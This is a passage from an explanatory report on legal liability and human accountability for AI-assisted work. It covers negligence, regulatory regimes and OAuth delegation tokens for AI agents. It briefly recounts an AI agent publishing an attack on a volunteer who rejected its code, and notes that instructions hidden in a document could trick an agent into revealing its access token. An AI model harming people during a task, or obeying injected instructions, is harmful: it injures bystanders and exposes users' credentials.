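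This puts application developers in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". Their customers may hold them liable, and they may be unable to pass the loss on to the model's developer. The taskforce also thinks a developer that issues updates to fix known risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage updates. A&O Shearman doubt that it will, because leaving a known risk in place makes both harm and a legal claim more likely.

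Professionals must meet the standard of a reasonable body of their profession when they use AI, as with any other tool. The taskforce lists ways to fall short, such as choosing an unsuitable system, failing to investigate an untested supplier, not understanding how the tool works, and putting a client's secrets into an insecure system. The failure closest to the procurement case is a lack of oversight, which Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, says includes giving a client an AI tool's output without reviewing it. Lawyers have already faced consequences for this kind of failure after filing AI-invented cases with courts.

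Mandagere also reports the taskforce's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess a client's chances of winning without telling the client, which is likely to be a breach of duty. Telling the client would not excuse careless work. Similarly, an "AI summary" label on the terms analyst's file would have warned the manager but would not have relieved him of comparing the summary with the contract.

Avoiding AI does not guarantee that a professional will avoid liability. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours, and an auditor for not using AI to look for fraud in a huge set of similar transactions. A&O Shearman have some doubts, because professionals would normally be free to choose between adequate tools. They expect liability mainly where the tool could have made a large difference.

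### Proving what caused the loss

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's failure. If an AI tool's summary of a contract left out a clause, this can be fairly easy, because anyone can compare the summary with the contract. It is much harder if nobody kept the tool's inputs or can explain why it produced the output it did.

English courts have a partial remedy for missing records. If records are missing because the defendant breached a duty, a court will read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). The taskforce suggests applying it to a developer that should have recorded certain inputs, or to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. A firm that keeps no record of how its staff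 used AI may therefore be worse off in court than one with embarrassing records.

Experts can also rerun an AI system with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have changed. This seems promising because nobody can rerun a human decision, such as a surgeon's, in the same way. It only works if someone kept the version of the model that made the mistake.

The House of Lords relaxed the ordinary test for causation in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where scientists could not establish which of several asbestos exposures had caused a claimant's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. It held that it was enough for a defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks courts might reason similarly about opaque AI, but courts have not yet applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it would be a bold argument in a dispute about an invoice.

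The other doctrine, material contribution, applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one run by an AI system, which negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The difficulty is clearer if there is a third plant and the waste from any two would cross the threshold. Each plant's operator could then argue that the river would have been polluted anyway, but material contribution rules out that defence for all three.

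Liability also depends on whether an AI system's own decision breaks the link between a person's carelessness and the harm, as a criminal's decision to stab someone normally breaks the link to the knife's manufacturer. The taskforce compares autonomous AI with a child, whose acts usually leave the careless adult liable even when the child acted deliberately. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons, also commenting on the statement, conclude that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does alone.

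### Blaming the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. It also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

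The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, but an English court would probably reach a similar result. The taskforce expects courts to attribute a chatbot's statements to a business that presents it as speaking with the business's authority. A business that clearly warns customers that nobody reviews the output has a better chance of avoiding liability.

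California law now bars Air Canada's first argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The law was largely a precaution, since the official analysis for the state senate, the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It cited Air Canada's attempt as an example of the defence.

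AB 316 still allows most of a defendant's other arguments. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A supplier therefore cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two arguments.

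The statute also creates no new duty of care, and it doesn't decide how a developer, a firm that modified the system and a user should share the loss. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expects older rules about defective products, component parts and failures to warn to settle much of that question. Other American states have their own negligence rules. The Ninth Circuit did not decide liability for wrongful harm when it ruled on Perplexity's shopping assistant.

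### Europe after the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving negligence claims to the differing laws of the member states.

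Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving AI liability rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the case for a new law with Jahangir (2026) that month in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many companies contribute to one AI system.

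The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers software and AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes how the directive helps claimants prove their case through wider duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that make a defect or its effects easier to show.

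Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day. By June, only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, claimants will generally have to rely on the older national law until the new one passes.

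The directive will offer little compensation for mistakes in office work. It covers people for death, injury, psychological harm and damage to their property or data, and companies cannot claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this limit with an example from banking. A firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money. JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

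Britain's equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is narrower still. It imposes liability without fault for defective goods, and the taskforce thinks it covers AI only inside a physical product such as a robot. Someone harmed by a faulty medical app might soon have a no-fault claim in an EU country but would have to prove negligence in England. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, is considering whether to extend the Act to software.

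### Is existing law enough?

The taskforce believes the law can manage without a special liability regime for AI, partly because judges have repeatedly adapted negligence to new technologies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise criticises scholars who assume AI is uniquely disruptive. Tort law has long dealt with human decisions, which are also imperfect.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards for AI, because many legal rules depend on intent and software has none. Under rules that depend on intent, people could avoid liability by having software do what they would otherwise do themselves. Under objective standards, a court can ask what reasonable care required, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of their conduct. These standards apply to the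 people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software, because the software is not the responsible party. In the case of the summary tool that dropped the penalty clause, a court would ask whether the analyst took reasonable care in relying on a summary, and whether the supplier took reasonable care in designing and testing the tool. The court would not have to know why the tool dropped the clause.

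Negligence does not require proof of intent, which is why the taskforce finds it easy to apply. To prove deceit over a chatbot's false statement, however, a claimant must show that a human intended the falsehood or was reckless about it, and also meant someone to believe it. Ayres and Balkin's worry is therefore justified for deceit claims.

Liability under an objective standard still depends on somebody having fallen short of it, and critics think AI will often make that impossible to show. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that foreseeability is central to tort law, while AI developers often claim that they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. The taskforce accepts that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

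The objection that an AI tool's error was unforeseeable is weaker than it looks when the error is a familiar one. The law generally asks whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and everyone who uses summary tools should know by now that they sometimes omit things. The objection is stronger for new kinds of behaviour. In one case, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer would have had to persuade a court that the operator should have expected something like that. The next victim will find this easier because there is now a known example.

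The hardest case is one where every party was careful. Suppose a developer tests its model well, an application company warns customers about known errors, and a user checks the output as thoroughly as the profession expects, but a serious error still gets through. Neither material contribution nor *Fairchild* helps the victim, because both require a breach of duty. The taskforce concludes that without fault or a contract, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the victim.

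Whether this is a flaw is a question of policy. The law leaves many accidents uncompensated, and Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as a way to govern foundation models. But a company that saves money by replacing clerks with software also removes the people whose carelessness it would have had to pay for, so it seems fair to ask it to cover some of the losses. Liability without fault would do this directly. The Law Commission has also raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. That would help victims only if the systems had money or insurance.

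### Who could sue over the penalty clause?

Suppose English law governs the packaging contract. The packaging firm can claim the penalty from the company under the contract without having to prove negligence. The company might argue that the penalty is too excessive for a court to enforce, but it could have made the same argument even if the manager had read every page. The packaging firm has no claim against the manager, because she signed for the company, and none against either analyst.

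Vicarious liability doesn't arise, since no employee wronged an outsider. The company has suffered the loss itself and can only try to recover it from someone else. It could in theory sue the terms analyst, because employees owe their employers reasonable care in their work. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held a lorry driver liable to his employer for damages it had to pay after he carelessly ran over a colleague. Employers hardly ever bring such claims, and British insurers later agreed to stop pursuing most of them. The analyst is much more likely to get a warning or miss a promotion. The manager owes the same duty, and her defence would be that she relied on a colleague's work, though that defence is weakened because the contract was in the folder.

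A claim against the summary tool's supplier would start with the supplier's terms, which may well limit its liability. If the company had to rely on negligence, it would also face the problem that English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or damage to property, unless the defendant took on a responsibility towards the claimant. The maker of a general summary tool could say that it never took responsibility for this contract or knew that it existed. It could also seek lower damages because the company's own staff failed to check. The taskforce thinks this partial defence, contributory negligence, is more likely to succeed against commercial users than against consumers.

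The supplier of the manager's memo agent has an even better defence, since its software accurately reported what was in the folder. Moving the dispute to California would change little, because AB 316 would stop the suppliers from blaming their software's autonomy, a defence neither would need. The revised EU directive would not help either, because the claimant is a company and its loss is financial.

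The company's position would be much stronger if it had paid an outside law firm to review the contract and a junior solicitor there had sent it the same unchecked AI summary. The firm would have owed the company a duty of reasonable care, both under their agreement and in negligence, and sending the summary unchecked would probably have broken that duty. The firm would be liable for its solicitor's carelessness, and its insurer would probably pay most of the damages.

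## Which laws and regulators require a named person?

No law required the manufacturer to name anyone as responsible for the packaging contract. The manager answers for it because the company authorised her to sign and expects her to explain how she used that authority. The law requires a human in charge only in certain fields, such as banking, auditing, drug manufacturing and automated decisions about individuals. Some rules only require an organisation to identify someone, while others require a person who can oversee the AI system or who actually made the decision. A bank can identify an executive who has never heard of the AI system, and a well-trained overseer may watch a system all day without making any of the decisions based on its output.

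### Identifying someone

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibilities to named people in banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It began in 2016, when confidence in the industry's oversight was low because of the financial crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). A parliamentary commission had complained in 2013 that top bankers dodged accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

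A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and it must file a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm later breaks a rule in that part of its business, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine the manager or ban them from such work, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. According to Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, the test is what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but it changed the law before that version took effect.

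The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, illustrates what the test demands. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the sister company was ready. A senior manager who accepts an AI supplier's promises too easily could presumably face a similar charge.

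Regulators agree that the UK's senior managers regime covers AI. According to the software vendor Aveni, a Treasury Committee report of January 2026 quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. The regulators have seen no need for a dedicated AI senior manager, so the law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests attention may fall on whoever heads a firm's operations.

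It is less clear what these managers have to do. According to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how the rules on individual accountability apply to AI. Another law firm, HCR Law, asks whether a senior manager can decide how to use a tool after learning its general premise and features, or must also understand its more complex parts.

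In July, the FCA published its review of AI in consumer finance, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the review found the regulatory framework sound "but under strain". The review ranks AI systems on a five-level scale of autonomy. According to Curvestone, another vendor, it found that the regime works well while AI supports human decisions, but comes under strain when people only approve or observe what the system does, because a firm then has more trouble proving that a human was meaningfully in control. CMS's *The Mills Review* reports that respondents wanted no new rules specific to AI, although the meaning of "reasonable steps" remained an open question.

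In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) as help with applying the existing framework. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what regulators expect. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The government wants to make the regime less prescriptive, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that a bill to do so had reached committee stage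 in the House of Lords.

The regime does not expressly require anyone to tell a senior manager what AI contributed to a decision, but it creates indirect pressure to do so. HSF Kramer advises firms to be able to show how their senior managers take reasonable steps, and a manager who cannot find out where the firm uses AI will struggle to show this. But taking reasonable steps usually means setting up decent controls, not inspecting each piece of work. If the packaging company were a bank, its head of operations could probably satisfy the FCA with a sensible policy on AI summaries, even though one summary had got past it.

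In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each federal agency covered by the government's AI policy to designate one or more accountable officials. These officials answer for how their agency implements the policy, report new high-risk uses of AI to the Digital Transformation Agency, and act as a point of contact. These duties don't require them to take part in decisions about individual citizens.

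The second version of the policy also requires agencies to designate accountable owners for particular uses of AI and to keep an internal register of those uses, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2025). An official could learn from the register that a benefits team uses a summary tool, but not which files the tool summarised that morning. The duties of accountable officials do not include finding that out.

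### When the named person also has to review

British audit rules go further by requiring a named person to sign a particular piece of work. Under the Companies Act 2006, when a firm audits a company, a senior auditor must sign the report in his or her own name on the firm's behalf. Being named does not add to the auditor's civil liability under the Act.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls it the first from any audit regulator in the world. The FRC says firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people qualified to sign audit reports for them, are still accountable for audit quality. Its executive director, Mark Babington, is quoted as saying "You can't blame it on the box" in Scottish Financial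 News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

Some examples in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) resemble the packaging contract case. If an auditor tells a tool to summarise a complex document without further instructions, the tool may shorten every part by a similar amount and lose something important. In another example, a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts may never look for other obligations in them.

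The FRC suggests that reviewing an AI summary may involve reading the source material, which would use up much of the time the summary saved. But it leaves the amount of review to professional judgement and accepts that less may be appropriate when a tool has tested well and staff know how to use it.

Audit comes closer than the financial regime to ensuring that the person who signs knows about the AI. In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the auditor records in the audit file that they used the tool and how its output affected their further work. The example illustrates what a firm might do and is not a rule. But auditing standards do require the partner in charge to review the audit documentation before dating the report, so the person who signs has a fair chance of seeing the note. The terms analyst left no such note in the shared folder, and the manager had no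 professional duty to look for one.

### Someone able to oversee

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places less emphasis on naming a person. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk AI systems, including many that sort job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

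Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

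Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This requirement is weaker than it may appear, because an overseer who is aware of the bias can still give in to it late in the day with thirty files left. The Act sets no limit on the number of files. A deployer might have to reduce the load as part of the "necessary support", but the Act does not define that phrase.

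The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. However, police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology, can skip the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

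None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote.

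The Act partly covers what the overseer must know. Overseers know that AI is involved because their job is to oversee it, and the provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits. But the Act does not require anyone to pass this knowledge on to a later approver. Suppose a recruiter uses a high-risk system to rank applicants and sends a shortlist to the head of department, who makes the appointment. The employer must tell the applicants that it used the system, but it does not have to tell the head of department.

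(The packaging contract would fall outside these rules in any case. Summarising a supplier's terms is not on the high-risk list.)

Singapore's framework for agentic AI also covers ordinary office work, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary. One of the framework's four parts is headed "Make humans meaningfully accountable", and most of its advice is about how to stop approval from becoming a formality.

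IMDA recommends that organisations choose checkpoints at which an agent must stop for human approval, such as before it makes a payment, permanently deletes data or does something unusual for it. The request should be short and clear and explain the risk, because few people can make sense of a long log. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to write down a reason. It should also monitor the approvers. If they almost never reject or change anything, or if they respond very quickly, they may be approving without thinking. These are only warning signs, since a very good agent would also give approvers little to reject.

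Tencent's coding assistant shows what a useful approval request might look like. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do and any side effects, so that an engineer doesn't have to approve the command on trust.

Of these rules and guidelines, Singapore's pay the most attention to what the approver sees, but they focus on actions an agent is about to take. In the packaging case, the sub-agent only read a file, the kind of step Tencent's assistant performs without approval. The manager would have received a short, clear request to approve the contract, but the request would still have left out the penalty.

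### Someone who really decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

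Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2018 that require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

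The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

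The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the customer. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. A customer would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank generally couldn't give because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

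The legally relevant decision can therefore happen before any human signs anything. Like the procurement manager, a loan officer in that position has a clear result from someone else's system and little idea of what went into it. But the judgment leaves open what counts as "strongly", and a bank whose staff regularly overrule poor scores for good reasons could argue that its own people decide.

Dutch courts have had to examine what human reviewers did. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It argued that the decisions were not automated, because its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and a specialist risk team then reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for most of the drivers, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than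 symbolic. Nobody on the team had spoken to the drivers, and Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

The district court found in 2021 that the system used by Ola, another ride-hailing company, made deductions from drivers' earnings for invalid journeys without any human involvement. Uber's case is more instructive for other employers because Uber did have people in the process. It lost because it could not prove that they had exercised judgement.

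Britain has since written this idea into its own version of the law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The definition is firmer, but it restricts organisations less often because the Act also allows more automated decisions than the EU does.

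Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be named. Uber's reviewers could have remained anonymous and still satisfied the court if Uber had shown that they were competent. The article also doesn't require anyone to tell the reviewer what the AI contributed, but it is hard to see how a reviewer could consider all the relevant data without knowing that one of the figures came from the AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached a similar position on drug manufacturing in April 2026, in a much clearer case. At Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, its inspectors had found insects, filth and leaves inside the building. Purolea had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. When the inspectors pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires, Purolea replied that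 the AI agent had not mentioned the requirement.

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter that followed, treats the failure to review these documents as a violation of an existing regulation, 21 CFR 211.22(c). That regulation makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised human in the quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the FDA's first citation of a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

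An American drug rule that long predates AI also requires one person to prepare, date and sign each master production record, and a second to independently check and sign it. Neither has to note that software wrote the first draft. The FDA's instruction to Purolea goes a little further in practice, because a reviewer must know which documents contain AI output to clear all of it.

Regulators can also pursue senior executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. He had delegated sanitation to others, but he was still liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. This makes the American rule tougher on senior managers than the British one, although an executive who was powerless to prevent or correct the problem would have a defence.

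### How the rules compare

These rules can be compared against the four conditions for really answering for a decision. None of them limits how much work an organisation may give one approver. Fines under the AI Act and the GDPR will mostly fall on companies, which often makes sense because the company decides how many files the approver gets.

| Rule | Can find out what AI produced | Time and skill | Power to refuse | Who faces consequences |
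|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime | Not expressly, but asking may be a reasonable step | Must be fit for the role; time not covered | Comes with the role | The firm, and a manager who failed to take reasonable steps |
| Australian government AI policy | Which uses exist, not what each contributed | Largely left to the agency | Largely left to the agency | Largely left to the agency |
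| UK audit rules | Probably, if the audit file records it | Competence required; time left to judgement | Yes | The firm and the auditor who signs |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Overseers yes, later approvers no | Competence, training and support | Yes | Mostly the provider or deployer |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Recommended when an agent asks for approval | Recommended | Recommended | Nobody, under the framework itself |
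| GDPR Article 22 | Implied | Competence required; time only implied | Yes | Mostly the organisation |
| US drug manufacturing rules | Implied by the duty to clear AI output | Training required; time not covered | Yes | The firm, and sometimes executives who could have prevented the violation |

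## How do computer systems record whom an AI agent is acting for?

When the penalty invoice arrives, the finance director may want to know who opened which files before the manager signed. The company's file store logs this, but it can only record the identity presented to it, so the log's usefulness depends mostly on how the manager's agent gained access.

### Borrowing the manager's login

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses the manager's own account, either with her password or through a browser where she is already signed in. When the sub-agent reads the summary, the file store logs a line such as "10:02, manager, opened contract summary". The line would be the same if she had opened the file herself, because either way the file store checks her password or browser session. An investigator might guess from the timing that software was responsible, since a person could not read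 nine files in four seconds, but a slower agent would not leave that clue.

As a result, the manager may have to explain why she ignored a file she never saw, and a dishonest employee can open a file and blame the agent.

Some companies instead give all their agents one API key, which is a long password for programs. The log then shows that software opened the file, but not which agent opened it or whom that agent was acting for. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. Other companies let agents use a person's credentials.

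### What an access token does

The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a program access someone's account without their password. People who click "allow" to let an app read their calendar are probably using it. The manager signs in to her company's authorisation server, the system that grants access, and approves the agent's request. The server gives the agent an access token, a short piece of data that the agent presents to the file store. The token allows limited access for a limited time, but many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one until it expires.

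A token can identify both the person and the software. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, recommends identifying the user in a field called `sub`, for "subject", and the agent in one called `client_id`. A file store that logs both fields can distinguish the manager's access from her agent's. The paper also recommends keeping the token away from the language model inside the agent, because an attacker could hide instructions in a document and trick the model into revealing the token.

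These two fields are enough when one person uses one agent. But the manager's agent started a sub-agent, and the sub-agent read the folder.

### A token for the sub-agent

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, addressed this kind of handover in 2020, before today's AI agents existed. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another. The result may be impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the manager, so the file store cannot distinguish the software from her. The log is then no more informative than it was with her password, although the token may give access to less. With delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the software acting for her.

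To get a new token, a program must send one that represents the person, and it may also send one that represents the software. Delegation is impossible without the second token. Even when the program sends both, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token includes both identities. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have a log that lists only people.

Suppose the manufacturer's server does issue delegation tokens. Decoded, the sub-agent's token might look like this:

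```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://files.manufacturer.example",
  "exp": 1772532300,
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "sub": "manager@manufacturer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/folder-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agents.manufacturer.example/memo-writer"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
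| `iss` | The issuer, which is the company's authorisation server |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the system that the token is for, here the file store |
| `exp` | The expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 3 March 2026 |
| `scope` | What the holder may do, here read the contracts folder |
| `sub` (top level) | The subject, meaning the person for whom the software is acting |
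| `act` (outer) | The current actor, which is the sub-agent |
| `act` (inner) | The previous actor, which is the memo agent that started the sub-agent |

A person passes a task to an agent, which may pass parts of it to other agents or tools. The token records this sequence, called a delegation chain. The earliest actor is the most deeply nested, so this chain runs from the manager to the memo agent to the sub-agent.

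The inner `act` field has no effect on access. Under the standard, a file store deciding whether to open the folder must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the company had barred the memo agent from the contracts folder, the file store could not refuse the sub-agent on the grounds that the memo agent had sent it. The earlier names can still help an investigator if the file store logged them.

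The names of earlier actors are also less reliable than the current actor's name, because a server that reissues a token has not necessarily authenticated those actors itself (McGuinness, 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*). The standard does offer a way to restrict who joins the chain. The manager's original token can include a field called `may_act`, which identifies software allowed to act for her, and the server can check this field before it exchanges the token.

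The exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old one. If the manager withdrew the memo agent's access at 10:01, the sub-agent's token might keep working until 10:05, unless the company had built a way to cancel both. This is a good reason to make tokens expire quickly.

### Standards still in draft

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but most work on AI agents is still in draft. The recommendations from Kasselman and colleagues are further along than most. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted them, and by September 2026 it had replaced their draft with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

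Under their July draft, an audit log must record at least the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, and an identifier that links related requests. The log must also show any later withdrawal of access and its cause. With such a log, the finance director could see that the sub-agent made the 10:02 visit while working for the manager.

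Other drafts have made less progress. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that a request for the user's consent should identify the specific agent requesting access. No working group adopted the draft, and it expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents. Like McGuinness's draft, it is a proposal from individuals rather than a working group.

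In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth and a related login standard with credentials made for agents. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe this work in *When Agents Act Unwatched* as treating authority as limited, auditable and revocable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly been gathering opinions. In NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind the agent's identity to a human's. They also asked about non-repudiation, which means that people cannot later deny what they authorised. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

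NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. In mid-November, the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), included a summary of the comments but did not yet list a guide, and NIST was still accepting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) The project starts with agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not have helped the matplotlib volunteer find out who was behind the agent that attacked him.

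### Owners and sponsors

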